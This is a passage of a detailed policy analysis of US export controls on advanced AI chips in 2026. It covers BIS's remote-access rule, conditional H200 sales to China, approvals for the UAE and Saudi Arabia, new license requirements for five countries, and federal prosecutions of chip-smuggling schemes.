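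BIS's argument is fair for data centers that bought their chips for one Chinese customer, but weak for ordinary cloud rentals. Whether it holds matters because the government generally has five years to bring a case, and the EAR bar anyone from knowingly using illegally exported chips. For now, the May 2026 reprieve that Hogan Lovells describes gives operators some protection but sellers none.

### Can BIS regulate a service through its hardware?

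The sponsors of the Remote Access Security Act said that BIS needed a new law. Senator Dave McCormick, who introduced the Senate version, said that BIS "has no authority to require a license" when bad actors train models on American chips remotely. Eleven months later, while the bill was still pending in the Senate, BIS issued a rule aimed at that activity.

The two can be reconciled, because section 744.24 requires a license for moving the chips, or changing their use, when the purpose is to provide remote access, but not for the remote access itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has long had the power to require licenses based on an item's intended use. A seller of machine tools, for example, may need a license if the buyer will use them to make missile parts, whether the buyer keeps the parts or makes them for a customer. As a matter of legal technique, BIS is therefore right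 to call the control an extension of existing ones.

Critics can answer that this distinction makes no practical difference. If BIS may forbid a data center to receive chips because of who will log in, it controls who logs in, and Congress has spent two years debating whether to give it that power. The objection is strongest where BIS relies on a change of use. A data center that bought its chips years ago and now signs a new client has not sold or shipped anything. Treating the new contract as a transfer follows the EAR's definition, but it comes close to licensing the service itself.

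A court may not decide the question for some time, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts most of what BIS does under it from the usual procedures for challenging an agency's decisions. A judge is more likely to consider it if the government penalizes an operator and the operator argues in its defense that BIS exceeded its powers.

In the meantime, the indirect method leaves gaps that the bill would fill. A data center that supplied Chinese companies before November 2026 and continues to do so in the same way neither receives new chips nor changes how it uses its old ones. That may be why BIS threatens such operators with "future export restrictions" instead of saying that they will be in violation. The threat is serious for operators that plan to buy more American chips, but much less so for those that don't.

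The larger gap is in the United States. Section 744.24 applies to exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country, so it doesn't cover a shipment from a factory in Texas to a data center in Virginia. A Chinese company that needs a license to rent 1,000 H200s in Osaka can therefore rent them in Virginia without one, unless some other restriction applies. BIS evidently knew this, since it describes its target as data centers in third countries. One practical defense of the gap is that American authorities can inspect a data center in Virginia much more easily than one in Johor. But if the danger is the model that the customer takes home, it is the same wherever the model was trained. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS require a license for rentals both in the United States and abroad.

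### Objections to the threshold and the rule

Garcia Herrero objects that the threshold is so low that it covers almost any AI data center. This is right in terms of size, since a 100-megawatt data center could exceed the threshold by renting about one percent of its chips to Chinese companies. But the threshold counts only the computing power supplied to restricted companies, so a data center with no such customers can ignore it, apart from checking who its customers are. The comparison with DeepSeek also suggests that a much higher threshold would weaken the rule considerably. At ten times the present level, a Chinese company could repeat the training of V3 in about two weeks at a single site.

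The restrictions mainly hurt countries that built data centers with Chinese customers in mind. Malaysia attracted 123.5 billion ringgit in data center and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026, and the restrictions may endanger projects that depend on Chinese demand, according to *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026). BIS can argue that those projects existed partly because of the gap in its rules, but the Malaysian investors could reasonably have relied on opinions that BIS had left in place since 2009.

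Chinese customers might also switch to chips made without American approval, above all Huawei's. The United States would then lose sales and influence, and Huawei would gain the customers it needs to improve its products. BIS heard the same concern about foreign substitutes after its first chip rule. The concern is serious over several years but weaker in the short term. Chinese companies went to Southeast Asia because the latest American chips were hard to get at home, which suggests that they didn't consider Chinese chips good enough. A data center outside China that switched to Huawei's chips would also take on a new legal risk, since BIS has warned that advanced Chinese-designed chips were probably made in violation of US rules.

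The hardest objection to answer is that a company can split its demand among several providers, or rent through firms that don't appear to be Chinese, so that no single operator sees a total above the threshold. The ban on indirect supply makes it illegal for an operator to knowingly supply a company through such firms, and the duty to check customers' ownership makes it harder for the operator to claim it didn't know. Neither rule helps much when a company uses several providers, because operators don't see one another's contracts.

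Splitting one training run among many small sites usually slows it considerably, because the chips have to exchange results constantly and links between distant sites are much slower than links within a building. Splitting is less of a problem for running a finished model, because each user's question can go to whichever site is free. The rule should therefore be better at preventing a large training run than at keeping Chinese companies from using rented American chips to serve millions of people.

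## Sales allowed on conditions: China, the Gulf and Southeast Asia

BIS can approve a risky sale on conditions instead of blocking it or allowing it freely. It can require, for instance, that the buyer screen its own customers or accept inspections. Lawyers call this risk-based licensing. In 2026 BIS applied it to H200s bound for China and to data centers in the United Arab Emirates. In November it also began requiring licenses for five more countries, mostly in Southeast Asia, which lets it attach conditions there too.

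### Before the H200

When the October 2023 rule ended sales of the H800 in China, Nvidia designed a weaker chip for its Chinese customers, the H20. It performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, for a TPP of 2,368, just under the 2,400 at which BIS begins to control chips of its density. In April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a license for the H20 anyway. The government relented in July, and in August Nvidia and its American rival AMD agreed to pay the government 15 percent of their revenue from selling the H20 and AMD's similar MI308 in China.

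China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspicions that its H20 chip had "back doors" through which outsiders could track it or shut it down. Nvidia denied this, but officials discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip.

In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which has nearly seven times the H20's TPP. BIS set out the terms in a rule that took effect on January 15, 2026.

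### Which chips qualify

Under the January rule, only chips below its limits on TPP and total memory bandwidth qualify for case-by-case review. BIS named two that qualify, the H200 and AMD's MI325X. The MI325X performs about 2,615 trillion 8-bit operations per second without sparsity, which gives it a TPP of about 20,920 (2,615 × 8).

| Chip | TPP (limit 21,000) | Memory bandwidth in GB/s (limit 6,500) | Qualifies? |
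|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Yes |
| MI325X | 20,920 | 6,000 | Yes |
| B200 | about 36,000 | about 8,000 | No |

The MI325X passes the TPP test by less than half a percent, so BIS probably set the threshold to include it. The threshold also excludes Nvidia's Blackwell data-center chips, including the B200. According to the Federal Register summary, the rule covers only chips that were already on sale in the United States when BIS published it.

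### The conditions, one by one

Besides meeting these limits, the exporter must certify a list of facts about its own sales and about the buyer. If it doesn't, BIS goes back to presuming denial.

The exporter must show that the computing power it sends to China and Macau is no more than half of what it has shipped of the same model to customers in the United States. BIS counts from the model's first shipment to commercial customers there to the date of the application. If Nvidia had shipped 1.6 million H200s to American customers by then, it could send up to 800,000 to China. Counting from the first shipment favors older chips with years of American sales. But as American customers move to newer chips, the H200's total will stop growing, and so will the amount that can go to China. The condition also rules out another chip like the H20 under this policy, because a chip not sold in the United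 States has an allowance of zero.

Sales to China may not delay any American customer's order for any of the exporter's advanced chips beyond normal waiting times. They also may not take up factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users. Compliance with this second condition is much harder to establish than a sales total. TSMC makes the H200 and the newer Blackwell chips with closely related processes, so the same production lines could arguably have made Blackwell chips for an American data center. Whether they would have depends on what Nvidia would have ordered without Chinese customers.

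A laboratory in the United States must confirm the technical specifications of every shipment before it leaves. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial stake in the sale beyond its fee, and no company from a D:5 country or Macau may control it. The laboratory can test a sample from each batch. BIS may disqualify a laboratory at any time for any reason.

The remaining conditions are about what happens in China. The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons use, and that nobody barred on those grounds will access them remotely. It must also describe the buyer's physical security and know-your-customer checks. If the buyer will rent out the chips, the exporter must give BIS a list of the intended remote users who are located, or have a parent company, in China, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or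 Venezuela.

A buyer that rents out computing power must also promise not to share the weights of models trained on the chips with any user not named in the license application, unless BIS agrees. This could affect Alibaba, which runs a large cloud business and publishes the weights of many of its Qwen models. Read literally, the condition would bar Alibaba from publishing the weights of a Qwen model trained on licensed H200s, because anyone could download them, including the Chinese army. BIS may have had in mind only models that cloud customers train on rented chips, but the text doesn't limit the condition to those.

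These conditions differ a good deal in how easily BIS can check them:

| Condition | What BIS receives | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip is within the limits | Laboratory certificate | An American laboratory |
| No more than half of US volume | Shipment figures | BIS, from the seller's records |
| No delay or lost capacity for US customers | Certification and supply data | BIS, in part |
| No military or intelligence users | The exporter's confirmation | Mainly the Chinese buyer |
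| Remote users are known and screened | A list and a description of the checks | Mainly the Chinese buyer |
| Weights stay with named users | A promise passed on by the exporter | Almost nobody but the buyer |

BIS says it will routinely confirm the certifications by whatever methods it thinks appropriate. It can check the facts on the American side well. But American officials can't inspect a data center in China without the Chinese government's cooperation, so the conditions on users depend largely on companies that answer to that government.

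### How the government gets its 25 percent

Trump wrote on social media that 25 percent of the H200 sales would "be paid to the United States of America", as ArcaMax reports. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and critics had already objected to the H20 deal on that ground. For the H200, the government used an import tariff instead. On January 14, 2026, the day before the rule took effect, Trump imposed a 25 percent tariff on chips such as the H200 and the MI325X that enter the United States and then leave again.

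TSMC makes these chips in Taiwan, but BIS promised case-by-case review only for exports from the United States, and it requires the laboratory tests to take place there. The testing condition has a security purpose, but it also means that an H200 has to enter the country, where customs officers can collect the tariff, before it goes on to China.

### What Washington approved

The Commerce Department doesn't normally publish individual licenses. In November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee released figures for the six months from December 2025 through May 2026. The committee's chairman, Brian Mast, called the release the most detailed disclosure in the history of the Export Control Reform Act, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026).

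Companies had asked to ship more than 3.4 million chips to China. BIS approved 879,868 of them, about a quarter, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). Tencent and its subsidiaries could buy 150,000 chips, Alibaba 75,000, Baidu 43,000 and the car maker BYD 4,000.

All four are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, and together they received 31 percent of the approvals. Chris McGuire, a former US official, called this "astonishing" and questioned whether Commerce had done any serious security review. The figure is a little less damning than it sounds, because the Pentagon's list mainly restricts the Defense Department's own purchasing and doesn't itself bar exports. Inquisitr also notes that some of the buyers were added to the list only after BIS had approved their licenses. But BIS asks exporters to confirm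 that their customers are not military users, and the Pentagon's view of those customers is surely relevant to whether that is true.

### What Beijing allowed in

A US license let Nvidia ship the chips, but the Chinese government also had to let them in and for months did not. In May 2026 Reuters reported that the United States had cleared about ten companies to buy the H200 but that none had received any. In July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that exports so far had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

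Deliveries picked up in August. ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s within a few weeks, and a few other Chinese companies expected similar amounts, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) explains that Beijing had begun to approve imports case by case, but required most of each company's licensed chips to stay outside the mainland. For most companies that meant Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run the chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*. China had in effect adopted its own conditional licensing, probably to leave room for Huawei and other domestic chipmakers.

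Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed products from its Hopper family, which includes the H200, in the quarter that ended in October, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). At around $30,000 per H200, that would be about 80,000 chips. This estimate is rough because prices vary and the sales may have included other products, but it is consistent with about eight companies receiving 10,000 chips each. It suggests that roughly a tenth of the approved chips had been delivered by late October.

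On November 17, Nvidia, the main seller, told investors that it was no longer shipping Hopper chips to China and had left such sales out of its forecast. After a year of conditional sales, the United States had approved about 880,000 chips, and China had received perhaps 80,000 to 100,000.

### Approving the data center once

BIS reviews each sale to China. Under the Validated End-User program, which it opened to data centers in October 2024, it reviews the buyer once instead. BIS created the program in 2007, at first for civilian companies in China and India.

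A data center operator applies by describing its security, its owners, its supply chain and its current and expected customers. It must keep records, report to BIS and let American officials inspect the site. A committee from several US departments decides on the application and may also ask the host government for promises. Operators in D:5 countries can't take part.

Operators can get chips faster because they can order them as needed. BIS can inspect the building, which a license for a single shipment rarely allows. But an operator's customers can change the week after the inspection, and BIS then depends on the operator's reports to find out.

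The AI Diffusion Rule would have based its worldwide system on such approvals. In July 2026, BIS revived the idea in a different form by naming approved buyers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) in its regulations.

### The UAE

The UAE wants to become a center for AI and has the money and energy to do it. In May 2025 it agreed with the United States on a group of data centers in Abu Dhabi that would eventually draw 5 gigawatts. The first would draw 1 gigawatt, enough to run about 780,000 H200 chips at full power, not counting cooling.

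BIS's rule of July 10, 2026 moved the UAE out of the country groups of concern for missiles and for chemical and biological weapons, and into A:5, the group for allies and close partners. That move would ordinarily have ended the license requirement for chips, since the 2023 rule exempted A:5 countries, but BIS wrote a separate requirement for the UAE. According to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), advanced chips can go there without a license only if the recipient and every end user are on a list of approved entities.

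The list includes government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or government contractors. It also includes two Emirati AI companies and the local subsidiaries of certain large American cloud companies. The two Emirati companies' approval expires on April 6, 2027, unless they "become US companies" first or BIS decides otherwise. BIS didn't explain what becoming a US company requires. It could mean moving the company's headquarters to the United States, selling a majority of its shares to Americans, or just registering a new parent company in Delaware.

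If one of the two Emirati companies buys 20,000 H200s in January 2027, it doesn't need a license. It would need one to transfer 5,000 of them to a state-owned oil company, because the oil company is not on the list. It would also need one to rent 1,000 to a company headquartered in Beijing, because approval doesn't override BIS's controls on particular users and uses, including the November rule on remote access. If it wants more chips in May, it may have to apply for a license like anyone else.

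### Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia received chips on narrower terms. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized the sale of up to the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips to Humain, an AI company owned by the Saudi sovereign wealth fund. It gave the Emirati company G42 the same allowance. Both companies had to meet security and reporting requirements.

That approval covers one company and a fixed quantity, so Humain needs new approval from the Commerce Department to buy more. The 2026 UAE rule sets no quantity limit for approved Emirati buyers. Morgan Lewis expects the United States to use that rule as its template for other partners, in the Gulf and elsewhere. Saudi Arabia is an obvious candidate because it also wants to build large data centers.

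### Five countries with a higher risk of diversion

In November 2026, BIS introduced a license requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It exempts companies that are headquartered in the United States, or whose ultimate parent is, as long as BIS receives the required reports.

Export requirements would differ for three companies building data centers in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. Google would need only the reports. The suppliers of a Malaysian bank and a Japanese cloud company would each need a license, although Japan is a close ally and the cloud company could receive the chips in Japan without one. If Google rented more than 757 H200s to Chinese companies in Johor, its supplier would also need a license under the remote-access rule.

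There is a reasonable security argument for the exclusion. BIS can subpoena an American parent's records, fine it and have its managers prosecuted, a much stronger threat than any it can make against a trading company in Kuala Lumpur. But the exclusion gives American cloud companies an advantage over Malaysian and Japanese competitors, which must wait for licenses. Smugglers could also set up an American parent company to qualify, which would be easy if BIS accepted a registered office as a headquarters.

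BIS said it chose the countries because of their "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) objects that BIS gave no evidence for each country. Some of that evidence may come from open investigations or intelligence, which BIS could hardly publish. But it could have published more general information, such as how many suspicious shipments it had traced to each country. Without such information, Brazil can't tell what it would have to fix to get off the list.

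The Bureau of Industry and Security threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and a lower standing. It may also require licenses for more chip sales, put the foreign companies involved on the Entity List, or temporarily ban exports to them. These threats are serious for Malaysia and Singapore, which depend on trade. They also raise the question of what a government has to do to avoid "tolerating" evasion of another country's law.

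### Singapore's answer

Singapore's ministries said on November 17 that they were studying the rule and talking to affected companies and the US authorities (Xinhua, *Singapore studies impact of new U.S. chip export controls*, 2026). Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development, wanted "trusted access" for legitimate businesses (Ng, *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*, 2026). She also said that Singapore would not condone companies that used the country to break foreign laws (AsiaOne, *Singapore engaging US, businesses after new AI chip controls*, 2026).

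Singapore's own export control law, the Strategic Goods (Control) Act, requires companies to get permits to export goods on a national list drawn from those of international export control groups, and anything that might go to a weapons of mass destruction program. Shipping a chip without an American license is not in itself a crime in Singapore, but lying to customs or a supplier about where the chip is going can be, so Singapore can prosecute some diversion as fraud.

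On November 24, the day after the United States put Megaspeed and six related companies on the Entity List, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said that Singapore does not enforce American export controls but does not want companies to use it "as a conduit" around them. *S'pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues* (Wong, 2026) reports that the two governments are working on a way to share information so that the United States can do its own enforcement. The prime minister said that Singapore doesn't have full information about where chips end up, and that it had asked the United States for help with its investigation but "not all of it was forthcoming."

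### Malaysia's answer

Malaysia had acted before the November rule. In July 2025, when Washington was reportedly considering restrictions on the country, the trade ministry announced that exporting American AI chips from Malaysia, or moving them through it, required a permit under the Strategic Trade Act and at least 30 days' notice to the authorities.

That measure covers chips leaving the country but doesn't tell the government who brought them in. According to AsiaOne's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026), the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament that Malaysia is struggling to enforce the new American rules because it lacks proper records of the country's chip customers. He had asked the United States for a list of them. Export permits are of limited use without such records, since smugglers won't apply for them and customs officers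 don't know whose chips to look for.

Johari had already told data centers to comply. The industry has attracted nearly $100 billion in investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that his ministry planned to notify 117 approved data center projects once Washington officially explained the requirements. The ministry also wanted to know how the rule treats data centers that serve third parties, according to The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026). A deputy minister promised a review of past shipments with help from customs, according to Alhadjri and Zain's *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*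 (2026).

Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim was less accommodating. He told parliament on December 1 that Malaysia would accept a US condition that American companies export the chips they make in Malaysia only to the United States, but would reject any condition that kept Chinese companies from investing and making chips in Malaysia for the Chinese market. His statement is largely separate from the US chip rules, though The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) presents it as a response to them. The November license requirement covers who may receive advanced chips in Malaysia, not where Malaysian factories send the chips they make.

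Both governments can fairly complain that BIS is threatening to punish countries for tolerating evasion while, by their account, withholding information they need to stop it. BIS could answer that Malaysia approves data center projects and runs its own customs service, so it could require importers of AI servers to register without waiting for Washington. Malaysia would probably have done so already if it had regarded diversion as its own problem. The new licenses should at least help BIS, which will learn from each application who is buying the chips. The reports required for American-owned data centers should give it the same information about most of the remaining chips.

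### Is it wise to sell on conditions?

Supporters of conditional sales to China argue first that American chip companies spend the profits on designing better chips and that the Treasury collects a 25 percent tariff. If Nvidia and AMD had delivered all 880,000 approved chips at $30,000 each, they would have taken in about $26 billion, and the tariff might have raised more than $6 billion. But Nvidia's actual revenue from China in the latest quarter was $2.4 billion, about 4 percent of the $57 billion in total revenue it reported for the same quarter a year earlier. Nvidia can evidently pay for its research without China, and it hasn't had enough chips for its other customers.

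A better argument for allowing sales is that they keep Chinese developers dependent on Nvidia. As with rented chips, business that Nvidia loses may go to Huawei, and developers who use Nvidia's chips also use its software, which makes it harder for them to switch later. BIS took a similar position when it wrote that the January rule was necessary to secure the benefits of American leadership in AI.

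Beijing seems to agree with this reasoning. The policy has achieved so little because Beijing kept most of the chips off the mainland to stop its companies from depending on the United States. It did let in tens of thousands once its companies needed them, and it might have let in more if Nvidia had gone on shipping. But a government that imports only enough foreign chips to cover what its own industry can't yet supply is not becoming dependent in any lasting way.

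Licensing also gives the government information. The House committee could publish each buyer's name and number of chips because exporters had applied for permission. Nobody has a comparable record of smuggled chips. Even a refused application shows who wants chips and how many. A critic might say this seems the wrong place to cut back on oversight, since a list of approved buyers is only useful if someone acts on it.

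The information also becomes much poorer once the chips reach China, where BIS has to rely on the buyer to report who uses them.

The main argument against the sales is that they give China computing power it couldn't otherwise get. At 40 percent of their peak 16-bit speed, Tencent's 150,000 licensed chips would reach the AI Diffusion Rule's threshold of 10²⁶ operations in less than three weeks. The 10,000 chips Tencent had received by August would take almost ten months. The danger therefore comes mostly from the sales BIS was willing to approve, and much less from the chips that had arrived by the time Nvidia stopped.

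Members of both parties made this argument from the start. At a hearing on the January rule, Mast warned that China would probably overtake the United States in AI if Nvidia's chips "were sold freely" to it, as Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026) reports. A week later, his committee voted 42 to 2 for a bill to restrict such exports, according to Roll Call (2026). David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, opposed the bill and endorsed a post that said it would limit the president's options in dealing with China.

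Defenders of the rule can say that the sales were restricted. The H200 has less than half the TPP of a B200, and the cap of half the American volume is meant to keep China behind in quantity as well. These limits are a good answer to the fear that China would overtake the United States through these purchases alone. They don't address the narrower worry about military use, because a few dozen chips can be enough for intelligence work, and no national cap can prevent such use.

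The conditions on users are the hardest to check. BIS has one way to enforce them, which is to refuse further licenses to a buyer it catches breaking its promises. This threat works only while the buyer expects more shipments and BIS has some chance of detecting violations. Nvidia's withdrawal gave buyers much less reason to expect more shipments, and BIS never had a good chance of detecting violations. Some members of Congress want chips that can report their own location, but a chip at its licensed location can still be used by a customer the license doesn't allow.

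BIS's policy is also oddly lenient in China, where BIS is least able to monitor the chips. BIS will consider an application from Tencent to buy H200s for a data center in Shenzhen on its merits, but it presumes denial if the same chips are for a data center in Osaka, even though Japan is an ally whose officials could help inspect the building. The tariff may be part of the reason, since it depends on routing chips through the United States, but BIS could have required the same route for chips bound for Osaka.

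## How chips are diverted and what the prosecutions show

Licenses and conditions work only if chips go where their sellers and buyers say they will. Diversion is moving a controlled item to a destination, user or use other than the one authorized or declared. It can happen at the border, if a shipper falsely labels a box of servers. It can also happen two years after a lawful sale, if a Malaysian data center that bought servers to serve local banks sells them to a dealer who sends them to China.

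### Resale, rental and old stock

A chip can be resold several times without being diverted. Until November 2026, a Singapore dealer could ordinarily resell H200s to a Malaysian data center without a license. If the dealer had told the manufacturer that the chips would stay in Singapore, the same resale would have been diversion, because Malaysia was not the declared destination.

A data center that rents out its chips doesn't move them. A Japanese operator that rented H200s to a developer in Hangzhou in 2025 was selling a lawful service, on the usual reading of the rules at the time. It would be different if the operator had told the seller that the chips were for Japanese banks when it had already promised them to the developer, because the declared user would not be the real one.

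Chips that reached China before a rule covered them are lawful too. A Chinese university may have bought its A100s in 2021, and an internet company its H800s in the summer of 2023. An American chip in a Chinese server room is therefore strong evidence of diversion only if no lawful sale could have put it there. Diversion is still a fairly safe inference for the B200, which BIS left out of its more lenient policy for China. It was nearly as safe for the H200 until licensed deliveries picked up in the summer of 2026. An investigator who finds an H200 in Shenzhen now has to check whether it came in a licensed shipment.

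BIS can penalize some sellers who did not know that their chips would end up in China. To win a criminal conviction under the export laws, prosecutors must also prove that the defendant acted willfully, which roughly means knowing that the conduct was unlawful. Their charging documents therefore include many private messages, forged papers and other signs of concealment. An indictment contains only accusations, and a guilty plea is an admission only by the person who makes it.

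### The usual route

In *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*, Dennis (2026) finds the same three steps in four federal cases. A front company buys the chips, false papers conceal the real customer, and the chips travel through Southeast Asia to China.

Several of the front companies were American. A sale inside the United States isn't an export, so a supplier needs no license to deliver H200s to a company in Texas. A license may be required when the Texas company ships the chips abroad, but by then the supplier may no longer be involved.

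Routing goods through Southeast Asia made the export papers look ordinary. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes a Los Angeles case in which the labels gave Malaysia or Singapore as the destination. Prosecutors said that exports to those countries did not require a license at the time, so the paperwork appeared valid when the goods left.

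BIS's November 2026 license requirement for Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries deals with this step, unless smugglers qualify for the exemption by using an American shell company as a parent.

### United States v. Liaw

The largest case concerns servers made by Super Micro Computer, a manufacturer in San Jose, California. On March 19, 2026, federal prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment of three men. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder, board member and senior vice president of the company, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker. Prosecutors charged all three with conspiring to violate the Export Control Reform Act, to smuggle goods and to defraud the United States.

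According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the scheme relied on a company in Southeast Asia that prosecutors call Company-1. Liaw and Chang allegedly directed its executives to order servers as if for the company's own use. The servers, many of them assembled in the United States, went to Super Micro's facilities in Taiwan and from there to Company-1. A logistics company then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. Neither the defendants nor Super Micro had a license to send them there.

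Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. News reports often mistake this total for the value of the servers the men diverted. Prosecutors put a figure on the diversion only for the period from late April to mid-May 2025, when at least $510 million worth of servers allegedly went to China. They evidently believe that much of the rest went there too. The rush ended at about the time the AI Diffusion Rule would have begun to require licenses for Southeast Asia, on May 15. That deadline may explain the hurry, although the Justice Department didn't make the connection in its announcement.

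Super Micro's own compliance team had doubts about Company-1, and it put shipments on hold and began audits as the orders grew, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a close reading of the indictment. Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases that made it look as if Company-1 had enough data center space for everything it was buying.

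If a seller doubts that a buyer has space for the chips, the buyer can show a lease. A forged lease can also satisfy the seller, unless the seller calls the landlord.

The auditors also wanted to see the servers. Prosecutors say that in August 2025 they saw non-working replicas of Super Micro's servers, which the defendants had set up in a rented warehouse after the real ones had left for China. The compliance team recorded 2,107 servers, EconoTimes reports.

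The Commerce Department was due to carry out its own inspection in December. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker preparing replicas for it, using a hair dryer to remove and reattach labels and serial-number stickers. Prosecutors also allege that Sun answered questions while posing as an assistant at the buyer's law firm.

Even perfect replicas should have raised the question of why a cloud company would keep 2,000 AI servers in a warehouse. It is hard to think of a good reason, because the servers lose value quickly as newer chips come out, and a company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on them has a strong incentive to use them.

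Super Micro isn't a defendant, as it noted in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026). Its chief executive, Charles Liang, said the men had deceived the company as well. Prosecutors' account partly supports him, since they allege that the defendants misled Super Micro about where its servers were going. But Liaw sat on the board, so the company's problem was with an insider as well as a customer. Its independent directors opened an investigation with outside lawyers.

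### The December 2026 indictment

On December 8, 2026, prosecutors unsealed a superseding indictment, which replaced the first one and added a defendant, Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a Chinese citizen who owns several companies. One of them develops components for Chinese missile and radar systems, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026).

Prosecutors now allege that some of the servers were for Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company, and its customers in China. In the Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026), the attorney general accuses Shao of using his companies as a front to hide who the servers were for.

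Super Micro put a compliance hold on Megaspeed around late February 2025. According to Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026), Liaw allegedly responded by asking Sun to order more than 1,000 Nvidia servers through a Japanese company, on Shao's behalf, and texted him that the real buyer was Megaspeed. In July, Liaw allegedly wrote to Shao, "Boss, can you quickly order 256 servers?" When The New York Times published an article about Megaspeed that October, Liaw sent Shao a screenshot, and Shao replied with a sobbing emoji.

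The message about the real buyer is much better evidence than the emoji, but it doesn't prove the charge by itself. In 2025, a seller could generally supply a Singapore company without a license if that company had no Chinese parent. Hiding Megaspeed's name would have let Liaw evade Super Micro's internal hold, but to show that he conspired to violate the export laws, prosecutors need evidence that he knew the servers were going on to China or were for a company headquartered there. They say they have this evidence in his messages with brokers, including some about delivery locations in China.

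Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court on May 3, 2027. Chang and Shao are fugitives. Shao is probably in China, so he is unlikely to face trial unless he travels.

### The broker's guilty plea

Sun is the only one of the four who has admitted guilt. China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026) reports that he entered his plea in Manhattan on October 8, 2026. A court filing released the next day showed he had pleaded guilty to four counts, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Three were the conspiracies in the original indictment, and the fourth was conspiracy to obstruct justice.

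Sun agreed to provide information and to testify if prosecutors ask. A judge will sentence him on September 8, 2027, four months after Liaw's court date, so he has a strong reason to help prosecutors until then.

His plea makes it very hard to argue that there was no scheme. It proves much less about Liaw, because a jury would have to decide whether to believe a man who hopes for a shorter sentence. The messages and the footage of Sun with the replicas don't depend on his honesty, but the footage is evidence against Sun, and prosecutors still have to connect it to Liaw.

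### Operation Gatekeeper

Prosecutors in Houston announced Operation Gatekeeper on December 8, 2025, along with the first conviction in an AI chip smuggling case, according to Click2Houston's *Sugar Land man pleads guilty to smuggling AI computer chips to China* (2025). Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, had pleaded guilty that October.

Hsu and his company admitted to unlawfully exporting at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, The Dallas Express reports. Dennis says the figure includes attempted exports, so not all of those chips necessarily reached China. Hsu and his company received more than $50 million in wire transfers from China, less than a third of the chips' value. Agents seized more than $50 million in hardware and cash.

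Hao Global's operation was much simpler than the one prosecutors describe in the Super Micro case. The US attorney called Hao Global "a shell company that had virtually no assets or resources." It bought the chips from a supplier in North Carolina and shipped them as "adapter modules" and "computer servers". Prosecutors also allege that workers at an American warehouse replaced Nvidia's markings with labels for SANDKYAN, a company that didn't exist.

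Agents arrested two other men. The Department of Justice's *Criminal Complaint* against one of them, Benlin Yuan, charges him with conspiring to violate the export laws from November 2023 onward. A complaint is an early step, in which an agent swears to facts that justify an arrest. Hsu's plea doesn't prove Yuan's guilt.

President Trump agreed to H200 sales to China that month, so a defense lawyer could ask how a chip can be too dangerous for Hsu to sell if the government is willing to license it. Prosecutors have a good answer, because a license identifies the buyer and lets BIS refuse the sale or set conditions, whereas a smuggled chip can go straight to a weapons laboratory.

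### Smaller cases and failed orders

In November 2025, prosecutors in Florida charged two American and two Chinese citizens, all living in the United States, over a company called Janford Realtor (Department of Justice, *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology*). According to prosecutors, Janford had never completed a real estate deal but received $3.89 million from China. The group allegedly exported 400 A100s through Malaysia and Thailand before agents stopped a shipment of 50 H200s. The 400 A100s have about as much total processing performance (TPP) as 126 H200s.

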